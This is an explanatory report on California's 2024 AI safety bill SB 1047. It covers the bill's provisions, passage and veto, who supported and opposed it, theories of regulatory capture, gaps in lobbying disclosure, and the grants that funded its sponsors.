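# Who paid for and against California's SB 1047, and whether either side captured the bill

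## The bill, its supporters and opponents, and the meaning of capture

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

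Much of the fight over the bill was about money. Some opponents said the bill came from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Some of the movement's donors fund work on catastrophic risk from AI. Other opponents said the bill would benefit the largest AI companies because smaller rivals could not afford to comply. Supporters answered that industry money had first weakened the bill and then killed it. These are all accusations of capture, and judging them requires knowing what the bill would have done, who supported and opposed it, and what "capture" means.

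### What developers would have had to do

The bill's duties applied to "covered models". Under the final text, this initially meant a model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost above $100 million, or an expensive enough modification of one. Most AI companies would never have trained a covered model.

As passed by both houses, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer to secure a model against theft and misuse before training it. The developer would also have needed, before training, the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", meaning a halt to training and to every copy under its control. It would have had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for dangerous abilities, when it would shut the model down, and which senior staff were responsible for compliance. The public would have received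 a redacted copy of the protocol, and the state Attorney General could have requested the full one.

Before releasing the model, the developer had to run the tests and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" remained, the developer could not release the model. From January 2026, it had to hire an outside auditor every year. A senior executive had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Other clauses protected whistleblowers and made operators of large computing clusters check the identity of customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

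The legislators defined "critical harm" narrowly. The definition covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it, and other harms of comparable severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

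The two sides' descriptions of the bill diverge most on liability. The Attorney General could sue for damages, court orders and a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, rising to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would be $10 million and then $30 million. The penalty applied only where a violation had caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, complained that developers would be liable for failing to foresee and block any harmful use by others. Assembly staff disagreed, writing in a floor analysis that the bill did not make developers strictly liable for harms that third parties caused. CalMatters reproduces the analysis in *SB 1047* (2024),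 its online record of the bill. The bill's wording supports the staff's reading, since the central duty was to take reasonable care. A company's lawyers might still have worried about what a court would call reasonable in a field with so few precedents.

The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve later changes to the definition of a covered model. One seat was for the AI industry and one for the open-source community, though no member could hold a financial interest in a company the board regulated. Finally, the bill would have begun preparations for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

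### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024, under a slightly different title, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024). The Senate passed it on May 21 by 32 votes to 1, with two Republicans voting for it and seven senators not voting. Three Assembly committees then approved it: Privacy and Consumer Protection in June (8–0), Judiciary in July (9–1) and Appropriations in August (11–3).

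The bill's amendments did not always favor the companies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) records that in June the committee removed an exemption for developers who certified, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous abilities. The committee also made outside audits compulsory from 2028. The August amendments moved the audits up to 2026, but they also removed a planned state office, the Frontier Model Division, and replaced a certification under penalty of perjury with an ordinary statement to the Attorney General. The final version also lacked a requirement, present in June, that developers and operators of computing clusters publish uniform prices and not discriminate among customers.

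The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 the next day, according to the California Chamber of Commerce's vote record (CalChamber, 2024). (The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) gave an early Assembly count of 41 to 9.) Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine over the summer. About a fifth of Assembly members did not vote. CalChamber counts such abstentions as help to a bill's opponents, because they hinder the bill as much as no votes do but let legislators avoid openly opposing a colleague.

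Newsom vetoed the bill a month later, objecting mainly that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people would use them. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each house. In August, the bill had received enough votes for that in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly.

### The sponsors

In California, a bill's sponsor is usually an outside organization that proposes or formally backs the bill, helps the legislator draft and promote it, finds witnesses and gathers letters of support. The legislator is called the author, whereas in Congress the member who introduces a bill is called its sponsor. Wiener was the author of SB 1047, and Senators Roth, Rubio and Stern were coauthors. A press release from Wiener's office lists the sponsors as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action.

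A sponsor has no vote but does much more than endorse a bill. When staff of the Assembly privacy committee explained the purpose of one exemption in the bill, they described it as the intent of "the author and sponsors." Legislators and sponsors commonly draft bills together in Sacramento, so who paid the sponsors matters more here than who paid a group that only signed a letter.

The sponsors had somewhat different aims. The public broadcaster KQED describes the Action Fund as the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that in 2023 organized a one-sentence public statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Encode Justice, a youth-led advocacy group, made a similar case about the most capable models. Economic Security California Action was the sponsor least concerned with catastrophe and focused on market power. It told legislators that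 Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models, and that this hurt startups. The group lost the provision closest to its purpose, the clause on uniform prices, which addressed that complaint.

Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action returned in 2025 to sponsor a successor bill, SB 53, with the group Secure AI Project, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

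### Who stood where

Groups register their positions with the legislative committees. The fullest list is the Assembly Judiciary Committee's from July 2024, which CalMatters reproduces. Several important parties took positions later or stated them through the press, so the table combines the July list with positions from press reports that summer.

| | For | Against | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
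| AI developers | Anthropic (by August); Elon Musk, head of Tesla and xAI | OpenAI (by August); IBM | Google (oppose unless amended); Meta (concerns) |
| Investors and startups | Imbue; Elicit; Lionheart Ventures; Mythos Ventures | Andreessen Horowitz; Y Combinator; more than 130 startup founders | Answer.AI (oppose unless amended) |
| Business associations | | California Chamber of Commerce; TechNet; Chamber of Progress; Silicon Valley Leadership Group | California Life Sciences (oppose unless amended) |
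| Advocacy groups, think tanks and unions | The three sponsors; Future of Life Institute; SEIU California; Consumer Watchdog | R Street Institute; Competitive Enterprise Institute | Electronic Frontier Foundation; Oakland Privacy (both support if amended) |
| Researchers | Yoshua Bengio; Geoffrey Hinton | Fei-Fei Li; Andrew Ng | |
| Politicians and press | Los Angeles Times editorial board | Nancy Pelosi; eight members of Congress | |

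The length of such lists means little, because each opponent counts equally, whether it is IBM, a small startup or the Flasher Barricade Association. In mid-June the Assembly privacy committee counted 19 opponents, nearly all of them business associations. Two weeks later the Judiciary list had roughly 170 opponents and just under 50 supporters. Most of the new opponents were small startups, and Y Combinator, an investor that trains and funds young companies, had written on behalf of dozens of them. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told Fortune (2024) that he had not expected a counter-offensive on this scale.

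Opponents called the bill's language vague and objected that the bill regulated models rather than their uses. OpenAI wanted Congress to set the rules, to avoid a patchwork of state laws, and suggested that companies would leave California. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the warning about companies leaving a "tired argument", because the bill would apply to any company that served Californians. In a letter that The Markup (2024) quoted, Y Combinator and the founders warned that vague wording could "kill California tech". The amendments did not win over the Chamber's coalition, which told legislators in CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), before the August vote, that no redrafting could repair the bill.

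### What counts as capture

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks and a critic of the large companies, raised the issue of capture early in the record of SB 1047. The first version of the bill let the state accept private donations to build CalCompute. The institute warned that the money would probably come from the same large companies that the bill was to regulate, and that this could "facilitate regulatory capture". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* analysis quotes the warning at length.

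George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the idea of regulatory capture its standard form in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). He argued that industries, as a rule, obtain regulation for themselves and shape it to their own benefit. A government can help firms in ways they cannot manage alone, by paying them subsidies, holding back substitutes for their products, fixing prices and keeping out new competitors. In return, the industry offers politicians votes and resources. It tends to prevail over the public because the gain from a favorable rule goes to a few firms, which each have good reason to organize, while the cost is spread across millions of people, for whom learning about the rule would take more effort than it is worth. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not admitted a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

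A company may therefore welcome an expensive rule if the rule costs its rivals more. But the theory is a weak way to judge a particular case because almost every rule benefits someone, so an investigator who looks only for beneficiaries will find capture in almost every rule.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, argues that scholars had often done this, and sets a stricter test. An accuser has to show that policy shifted away from the public interest and toward that of an interest group, that the group sought the shift, and that its efforts caused it. A company that lobbies hard but gets nothing has not captured anyone, and neither has one that profits from a rule it never asked for. The book also describes "corrosive" capture, in which an industry uses its influence to weaken or remove regulation. Stigler's airlines, by contrast, wanted a strong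 regulator to keep out competitors.

The test has to be loosened to fit SB 1047. Carpenter and Moss had in mind a regulated industry that repeatedly bends policy, but SB 1047 was a single bill that never became law, and it would not have regulated some of the donors accused of capture. Counting any special interest as the industry, and one episode as a pattern, makes the accusers' case easier to prove. Showing what the public interest required is still their hardest problem, because experts disagreed about the bill. Hinton said in a release from Wiener's office that it took "a very sensible approach", while Ng told Fortune that sensible proposals for regulating AI existed and this was not one of them. The other two conditions are easier to investigate, because they concern what people asked for and what they got.

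Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described a pattern that both sides of AI policy now invoke. His 1983 paper "Bootleggers and Baptists" uses the example of laws that close liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign openly for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers also favor the laws, which remove their legal competition for the day. The two groups never need to meet. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers can use their profits to reward those who do.

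Critics of SB 1047 cast the safety campaigners as the Baptists, who support a law on moral grounds, and the big AI companies as the bootleggers, who profit from it. The comparison fits the opposition about as well. Startup founders and open-source developers made the sympathetic public case, while the companies the bill would have regulated had the more direct stake. An investigator can use either version to decide where to look for money, but not to judge whether the bill was good, because people can profit from good laws as well as bad ones.

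### Three different accusations

People on both sides often ran the charges together, though each names a different culprit and needs different evidence.

The charge against the donors is that wealthy people with a particular view of AI risk paid for the sponsors, who then wrote that view into the bill. An accuser would need to show that money reached a sponsor and that legislators adopted provisions because the sponsors pressed for them, and give some reason to think those provisions served the donors at the public's expense. The last step is difficult because most people also want fewer catastrophes. The accuser would have to argue either that the donors distorted the state's priorities or that they stood to gain in some more ordinary way.

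The charge against the large AI companies is the kind Stigler described, that they wanted the bill to keep out competitors. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the Assembly privacy committee that the bill would "entrench the largest incumbent players". Proving the charge would require evidence that large developers asked for the bill, or for clauses in it that hurt smaller rivals more than themselves. Their public positions are poor evidence for this, since OpenAI opposed the bill, Google opposed it unless amended and Meta voiced concerns. But these positions don't rule it out, because Yandle's bootleggers, who profited from a regulation, did not campaign for it in public.

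Those who call the outcome corrosive capture claim that companies and investors that wanted to avoid regulation got the bill weakened and then vetoed. The opponents' intent is clear, since they lobbied openly for this result. But an accuser must show that, without their pressure, Newsom would have signed the bill or the bill's author would have kept its stronger clauses. The veto went against the public interest only if the bill served that interest, and experts disagree on whether it did.

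Donors could have captured the bill while AI companies also wanted it as protection from competitors. Economists call this kind of alliance "Baptists and bootleggers", because some supporters back a rule on principle and others for profit. But the same company is unlikely to have both wanted the bill for protection and paid to defeat it. Those two charges could still be true of different companies. By the end of August, Anthropic was backing the bill and OpenAI was fighting it, so the evidence has to be assessed company by company.

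## What lobbying and nonprofit records reveal and leave out

California requires organizations that lobby to report what they spend, and federal law requires most nonprofits to make their tax returns public. Much of what outsiders know about the money for and against SB 1047 comes from these records. They rarely break spending down by bill, so most claims about what someone spent on SB 1047 are estimates.

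### Who has to report

California's lobbying rules come from the Political Reform Act, which voters passed in 1974. The Fair Political Practices Commission interprets the act, and the Secretary of State collects the filings and publishes them in an online database called Cal-Access. The act treats a governor's signature or veto as part of the legislative process, so pressing Newsom for a veto in September 2024 counted as lobbying, as did pressing a legislator.

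According to the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Lobbying Manual* (2019), an employee becomes a lobbyist by spending at least a third of their paid time in a calendar month in direct contact with state officials, and an outside contractor by earning at least $2,000 in a month for such contact. An organization that employs a lobbyist or hires a lobbying firm is a "lobbyist employer". Lobbying firms and employers with in-house lobbyists must register with the Secretary of State, while an employer that only hires a firm files a form authorizing the firm to act for it. All these firms and employers report every quarter, even if they did no lobbying.

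Anyone who spends $5,000 or more in a quarter to influence state decisions must file a report, even without a lobbyist, according to *Lobbying Rules*, the Fair Political Practices Commission's current overview. This includes spending on advertisements that urge readers to call their legislators. These "$5,000 filers" do not register, and they file nothing for quarters in which they spend less. A group that spent $4,900 in each of the first three quarters of 2024, nearly $15,000 in all, could have campaigned on SB 1047 from its introduction to its veto without filing a report.

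### What the quarterly reports contain

Lobbyist employers file Form 635, which lists the bills and regulations they lobbied on and gives four totals: pay for in-house lobbyists, payments to lobbying firms, meals and gifts for officials, and "other payments to influence". The last category includes advertising, polling and the pay of other staff who help with lobbying. The form lists campaign contributions separately and leaves them out of the grand total. Lobbying firms file Form 625, which names each client, the amount the client paid and the bills the firm lobbied on for that client. People and groups that hire no lobbyist or lobbying firm but spend $5,000 or more in a quarter to influence state decisions file Form 645, a shorter version of Form 635.

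The main limit of the lobbying records is that filers list the bills they lobbied on but not how much they spent on each. The Fair Political Practices Commission illustrates Form 635 with an imaginary association of care providers that spent $116,556.96 in a quarter and lobbied on five bills and one regulation. The association had to itemize a $23.19 breakfast for a senator, but the form has no place to report the cost of lobbying on a particular bill. The commission's regulation *Reports by Lobbyist Employers and Persons Spending $5,000 or More* makes it optional even to separate spending on lobbying the legislature from spending on lobbying state agencies.

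A lobbying firm's report can help show, to a limited extent, which bills a client's money went toward. The imaginary association paid a firm $9,000, and the firm listed only three of the five bills for the association, so none of that money went toward the other two. But the association also spent about $62,000 on its own lobbyists, and the filings don't link that money to particular bills.

Form 635 also has no space for whether the filer supported or opposed a bill. That information has to come from public statements, committee analyses or the letters that groups send to legislators. CalMatters (2026) reported that the legislature does not routinely post those letters online, and that two bills that would have required this never got a hearing in the Assembly. California does not require anyone to disclose which offices a lobbyist met with or which lobbyist worked on which bill, according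 to LAist's *Special interests poured more than half a billion dollars into California lobbying* (2025), a reprint of a CalMatters analysis.

The reports also come late. Filers had until October 31, 2024, to report their spending for July through September. By then the legislature had passed SB 1047 and Newsom had vetoed it. The official figures available that August covered spending only through June, before much of the opposition had organized.

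Legislators passed SB 459 in 2022 to fix part of this. Under the law, an organization that hires a new lobbying firm for $5,000 or more in the last 60 days of a session will have to report the payment and the bills involved within 48 hours, the Franchise Tax Board's *Bill Analysis* explains. Large buyers of advertising about legislation will have 72 hours to report the cost, the bill and their position on it. But these rules take effect only a year after the Secretary of State certifies a replacement for Cal-Access, and the replacement was still unfinished in December 2026. *California's outdated campaign website still isn't fixed after 10 years* (Lathan, 2026) reports that the office had just moved the launch from November 16 to February 16. The rules therefore did not cover the lobbying on SB 1047 and are unlikely to apply before 2028.

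California rarely audits lobbying filings. The Franchise Tax Board, which is mainly a tax collector, should have audited more than 1,200 lobbying firms and employers between 2019 and 2025. It completed five audits, none of which found wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Skirts Mandated Checks on Lobbyists Spending Millions* (2026). The 2024 figures are essentially self-reported, under penalty of perjury.

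### Estimating spending on one bill

A company might report $300,000 of lobbying in a quarter and list 30 bills, including SB 1047. (The numbers are invented.) The report would look the same whether the company spent close to zero on SB 1047 or close to $300,000. It may have sent one email about SB 1047 and spent the rest fighting a tax bill, or it may have spent nearly everything on SB 1047 and made a brief phone call about each of the other 29 bills.

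Dividing the total evenly gives $10,000 a bill. This convention assumes that the company put the same effort into every bill, which is almost certainly false. The estimate also depends on how many minor bills the company lobbied on. If it had skipped 20 of them and spent the same total, the estimate for SB 1047 would have tripled to $30,000, even with no change in its work on SB 1047.

Suppose a company opposing SB 1047 reports $300,000 in lobbying for a quarter and lists 30 bills, while one of the bill's sponsors reports $60,000 and lists two. The company spent five times as much in total. But if each total is divided evenly among the bills listed, the sponsor spent three times as much on SB 1047, $30,000 to $10,000. Accurate figures from the same two filings can therefore make either side look like the bigger spender.

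The total sets an upper limit on what an organization reported spending on a bill. That limit is informative for a group that lobbied on one or two bills but nearly useless for a company that lobbied on dozens.

A company's total lobbying spending can be a misleading measure of what it spent on one bill. Google paid $9.75 million to two associations in the third quarter of 2024, when the legislature passed SB 1047, but CalMatters (2024) reported that the associations ran advertisements against two bills meant to make technology platforms pay for journalism. Because Google was fighting other bills at the time, the jump in its spending is weak evidence that the money went toward defeating SB 1047.

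Some lobbying money appears in Cal-Access twice. Google reported paying $7 million to the Computer and Communications Industry Association, and the association reported the money again when it spent it. Similarly, when an employer hires a lobbying firm, the employer reports the fee as a payment and the firm reports it as income. Adding up every filing that mentions SB 1047 would therefore overstate the total, even if each filing were accurate.

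### Nonprofit returns and grants

Most nonprofits file a public Form 990 with the IRS each year. It lists the organization's income and spending, the pay of its senior staff and the larger grants it made. Any lobbying figure a charity reports on the form covers the whole year and combines federal, state and local lobbying. A charity whose financial year ended in December 2024 could file as late as November 2025, more than a year after the veto.

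Donors to nonprofits can usually stay anonymous. Charities organized under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which may lobby only within limits, report their large donors to the tax authorities but can remove the names from the public copy. Section 501(c)(4) groups, which may lobby without that limit, no longer have to give the authorities their donors' names. Trade associations don't have to report the names of members who pay them either. Private foundations must name their donors and list their grants, but a donor can avoid being named by giving through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that then makes the grant in its own name.

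Some grantmakers publish more than the law requires. Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, lists most of its grants online with the recipient, amount and purpose. Such a database can show that an organization received money, and often what the grantmaker intended it for. Because publication is voluntary, a grant's absence from the database is only weak evidence that it was never made.

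Federal tax law distinguishes research grants from payments for lobbying. It penalizes private foundations that earmark grants for lobbying, but a study can take a position on a bill without counting as lobbying if it sets out the facts fully and does not urge readers to act on the legislation.

A charity's research grant shouldn't be added to a lobbying total just because it can help lobbying indirectly. Critics can fairly point out that the grant can free up the charity's other income for lobbying, and that lobbyists may cite the research. That justifies investigating whether funded research influenced the bill. But if indirect help counted as lobbying, a technology company's research budget would also count whenever its engineers' work helped its lobbyists.

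### Influence that escapes the lobbying reports

California's lobbying reports leave out much political work, but they do cover some polls and media campaigns. According to the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Other Payments to Influence Fact Sheet* (2016), filers must report these when they pay for them to influence legislation. Filers must name anyone they pay $2,500 or more in a quarter for such work and give a code for its main purpose, such as "A" for advertising, but the code does not identify the bill.

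| Activity | What filers report | What can go unreported |
|---|---|---|
| Websites and op-eds | Publicity intended to influence legislation | Unpaid writing; newspapers' own editorials; small campaigns by groups that do not have to file |
| Polls | Polls that are part of a lobbying effort | Polls for other purposes, even if campaigners later quote them |
| Research grants | Research for use in lobbying | Research that the funder would have paid for anyway |
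| In-house staff time | Pay of employees who spend 10 percent or more of a month on lobbying | Pay of other non-lobbyist staff who spend less |
| Trade association dues | Extra payments specifically for lobbying | A member's ordinary dues, even if the association spends part of them on lobbying |

The exemption for staff time helps both sides. Alliance for Justice's *Practical Guidance CA Lobbying* (2023) advises nonprofits that they can avoid reporting any staff pay by keeping each person's lobbying below 10 percent of a month. A large company can do the same with more people. If ten employees each spent 9 percent of their time on SB 1047, they would have done 90 percent of one full-time job, and their employer would not have had to report any of their pay.

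The exemption for dues mostly hides business money. Trade associations report what they spend on lobbying but not how much each member contributed. Ten or more organizations that pool money to hire a lobbyist are a "lobbying coalition", which must name its members and what each paid, but a standing trade association does not count as one.

Companies can also work through smaller allies. The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill officially* (2025) describes how Google recruited small businesses to oppose a California privacy bill that Google had not officially opposed. This does not show that anyone recruited the startups that opposed SB 1047, but it does mean that a long list of small opponents is poor evidence of who organized or paid for a campaign.

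### Comparing the two sides fairly

Spending for and against SB 1047 has to be compared over the same period, so an annual figure from a nonprofit's tax return can't be compared directly with one quarter of a company's lobbying. The natural choice is January through September 2024, the three quarters in which the bill was introduced, passed and vetoed. This period includes about five weeks before the bill's introduction because lobbying reports are quarterly.

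The comparison also has to measure one side's lobbying spending against the other's. Campaign contributions, research grants and general operating budgets may buy influence too, but they need separate totals and must be included for both sides or neither. An estimate that uses the even split for the companies has to use it for the sponsors as well, and it should count a payment that appears in two reports only once.

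A funder's role in the debate over SB 1047 depends on how much of its money reached the organizations that worked on the bill, and what they did with it. Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants paid for work in many places on many subjects, and most of that work would have gone ahead without the bill. Counting all of those grants as support for SB 1047 would be as misleading as counting all of Google's 2024 lobbying spending as opposition to it.

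## Who funded the bill's sponsors

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, probably gave more than half of the money that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund raised in 2024. The Action Fund was the sponsor with the closest ties to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy gave larger sums than Tallinn, but to the Action Fund's sister charity, and its four known grants all came before Wiener introduced SB 1047. Tallinn was also due to give a small grant to Encode Justice, another sponsor, in the second half of 2024. Three published lists of his grants from late 2023 and 2024 do not include the third sponsor, Economic Security California Action.

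### The charity and the Action Fund

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) formed in 2023, sponsored the bill. It is separate from the Center for AI Safety, a 501(c)(3) charity that does technical research and tries to bring more people into the field. People often call the sponsor "the Center for AI Safety", as Scott Alexander did in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*.

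Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher, runs the charity and is president of the Action Fund. The fund's 2024 tax return, republished on Siviq, lists the presidency as unpaid and taking about five hours a week. Alexander notes that Hendrycks advised Elon Musk's company xAI on safety, so the head of one sponsor had a tie to an AI developer too.

The table lists the main known grants to the two organizations and to Encode Justice. The amounts from the second half of 2024 are recommendations that Tallinn had endorsed, and a few grants in that round may not have been made.

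| Recipient | Donor | Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety (charity) | FTX | 2022 | At least $6,500,000 | – |
| | Open Philanthropy | November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support |
| | Open Philanthropy | February 2023 | $1,433,000 | Philosophy fellowship, workshop, prizes |
| | Open Philanthropy | April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support |
| | Open Philanthropy | October 2023 | $1,866,559 | General support ("exit grant") |
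| | Tallinn | Second half of 2023 | $909,154 | General support |
| | Tallinn | 2024 | $1,000,000 | General support |
| | Tallinn | 2024 | $300,000 | Research relevant to a federal agency |
| | Tallinn | Second half of 2024 | $1,146,000 | General support |
| Action Fund | Tallinn | Second half of 2023 | $600,000 | General support |
| | Tallinn | 2024 | $1,000,000 | General support |
| | Tallinn | Second half of 2024 | $1,621,000 | General support |
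| Encode Justice | Tallinn | Second half of 2024 | $50,000 | General support |
| | Future of Life Institute | Published February 2025 | $250,000 | General support |

The grants to the research charity and the Action Fund total about $25.6 million. Most of that went to the charity, and about 80 percent of the total predates the bill. The Action Fund spent only $2.5 million on all its work in 2023 and 2024 combined. An opponent of the bill who presented the $25.6 million as the money behind SB 1047 would therefore be overstating the amount.

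### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy recommends grants, and Good Ventures, its main funders' foundation, pays for many of them. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* described the charity's work as technical research and field-building. Five months later, Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* also listed advocacy. Open Philanthropy therefore knew that it was giving unrestricted money to a group that did some advocacy. But the recipient decides how to spend general support, and a charity can use only a limited part of its budget for lobbying.

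The February 2023 grant had narrower purposes. It paid for a fellowship for philosophers working on AI safety, prizes for competitions at NeurIPS (a large AI conference), and a workshop on adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to fool it. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* lists no purpose related to legislation.

The October 2023 grant is the most relevant to SB 1047 because of its timing. It was an exit grant, a last payment that gives an organization time to find other donors. According to Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*, it was meant to cover about a year of the charity's operations. The money would have lasted until roughly October 2024, so it was probably still helping to fund the charity while the Action Fund lobbied for SB 1047. But four months before Wiener introduced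 the bill, Open Philanthropy had already decided to stop funding the charity, which would be an odd choice for a donor counting on Hendrycks's organizations to pass a law in 2024.

Some of this money appears in more than one source and could be counted twice. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists $9,185,729 from Good Ventures to the charity in 2023. That is exactly the sum of the November 2022 and April 2023 grants on Open Philanthropy's site, so it is the same money. The profile also lists $2.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which hosts donor-advised funds, so the original donors are unknown. Some of it could have come from donors already in the table.

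OpenAI's nonprofit was one of the charity's smaller donors. It gave $333,333 in 2024, the year OpenAI came out against SB 1047, so a donation to the charity was not necessarily support for the bill.

### The FTX money

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, transferred at least $6.5 million to the charity in 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's largest donors until the exchange collapsed that November. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reported that FTX's bankruptcy estate asked a Delaware court in October 2023 for a subpoena to obtain records of the payments and any related contracts. The request was part of a wider investigation into money that had left FTX before the bankruptcy.

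FTX may have provided nearly all of the charity's income in 2022. Cause IQ, another site that compiles nonprofit data, lists the charity's total revenue for that year as $6,660,060. FTX's transfers and Open Philanthropy's November grant total $11.7 million, so the charity can't have counted both in full as 2022 revenue. Since the tax data put the Good Ventures payment in 2023, most of the 2022 revenue probably came from FTX.

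This supports the claim that effective-altruist money built the charity. It is much weaker evidence about SB 1047, because FTX collapsed before the Action Fund existed and about 15 months before Wiener introduced the bill.

### Tallinn's grants to the Action Fund

Tallinn gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organizes grant rounds for him and sometimes for other donors. In each round, a panel of "recommenders" estimates how much good each applicant would do with additional money. Software combines the estimates into proposed grants. Tallinn sets how much weight each recommender gets and can adjust the final amounts, so the panel's role is advisory.

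Some applicants receive an advance, called a Speculation Grant, before a round is over. If the advance is larger than the final recommendation, the applicant keeps it and gets nothing more. If it is smaller, the applicant also gets the difference. The announcements list both amounts, and adding them together would overstate what the applicant received.

For the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists recommendations for the Action Fund of $397,875 from one source and $22,125 from another, with an advance of $600,000. The advance was larger than the two recommendations combined, so the Action Fund's total was $600,000. If all of it arrived in 2023, it made up 83 percent of the $718,870 the Action Fund raised that year.

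Tallinn gave the Action Fund another $1 million in 2024 through a separate committee made up of himself, two advisers and a few anonymous voters. The committee does not take applications. Its members look for groups that could advance their priorities and approach them, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* page, so the committee probably contacted the Action Fund first. The gift was for general support. The committee's list gives only the year, so the money could have come before or after the veto.

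The Action Fund was also due $1,621,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's regular round in the second half of 2024, more than any other organization in the round. That total included an advance of $1,120,000. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) shows that the recommenders worked in three groups. The main group accounted for $1,508,000 of the recommendation. A group concerned with freedom added $42,000, a group concerned with fairness added nothing, and the rest came from an average of all the recommenders' estimates.

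The Action Fund received $3,532,366 in contributions in 2024. Tallinn supplied roughly 60 percent of that if his $1 million gift and the $1.12 million advance were all it received from him that year, or 74 percent if the rest of the recommended grant also arrived before the end of December. The remaining $0.9 million to $1.4 million came from donors whose names do not appear in the public copy of the return. They could include people close to Open Philanthropy, or people with no connection to effective altruism.

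Whether Tallinn counts as an effective-altruist donor depends partly on how the term is defined. His grants from late 2023 include $405,000 for three teams at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organizations. But he also gave $1 million in 2024 to the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, and that year's regular grant round included a recommended $518,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with no obvious place in the movement. He has his own long-standing concern about AI risk, and although his giving overlaps heavily with the movement's, it would be misleading to call him simply its representative.

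### What the Action Fund spent

The Action Fund's spending rose from $139,139 in 2023, when it operated for only part of the year, to $2,394,762 in 2024, when it sponsored SB 1047. SB 1047 is the only bill it named in its 2024 tax return's description of its work, which suggests that the bill was a large part of that work.

| Action Fund spending, 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Outside lobbyists | $501,237 |
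| Lawyers | $476,914 |
| Other outside services | $765,098 |
| Staff pay and benefits | $570,202 |
| Advertising | $164 |
| Everything else | $81,147 |

The $501,237 for outside lobbyists covers both Sacramento and Washington. The Action Fund registered to lobby the federal government in September 2023, five months before SB 1047 was introduced, and says its mission is to promote both federal and state policies. The sum is therefore the most it could have paid outside lobbyists to work on the bill in 2024, and the real amount was probably lower.

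The Action Fund also lobbied through its own staff, but it had only four employees all year. The two highest paid were Varun Krovi, the executive director, at $293,975 including benefits, and Nathan Calvin, the senior policy counsel, at $132,280. Even if all four employees and every outside lobbyist had worked only on SB 1047, the cost would have been $1.07 million.

Some of the money the Action Fund spent on lawyers and other services may also have gone toward the bill, since drafting a law takes legal work and promoting one often takes consultants. The Action Fund spent $2.4 million in total in 2024, so it could not have spent more than that on SB 1047 that year. That total excludes the $98,798 worth of donated services and facilities it received.

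The Action Fund reported in its return that it paid no contractor more than $100,000. If so, it must have divided its lobbying fees among at least six firms or individuals, and its fees for lobbyists, lawyers and other services among at least 18, which is a lot for an organization with four employees. It may have hired many specialists for small jobs, or the return may be wrong on this point.

Donors gave the Action Fund considerably more than it spent in 2024, and its net assets rose from about $580,000 to $1.76 million over the year. At least some of Tallinn's money was therefore still unspent three months after Newsom's veto, so his grants don't measure how much the Action Fund spent on the bill. The Action Fund also reported that it took no part in political campaigns that year.

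### Encode Justice

Encode Justice had different donors from the Action Fund when the campaign for SB 1047 began. The profile *Encode Justice* on InfluenceWatch, a site run by the conservative Capital Research Center, lists Omidyar Network (the philanthropic organization of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar), America's Promise Alliance, the We Are Family Foundation, the Princeton Prize in Race Relations and individual donors. None of these is a typical effective-altruist funder.

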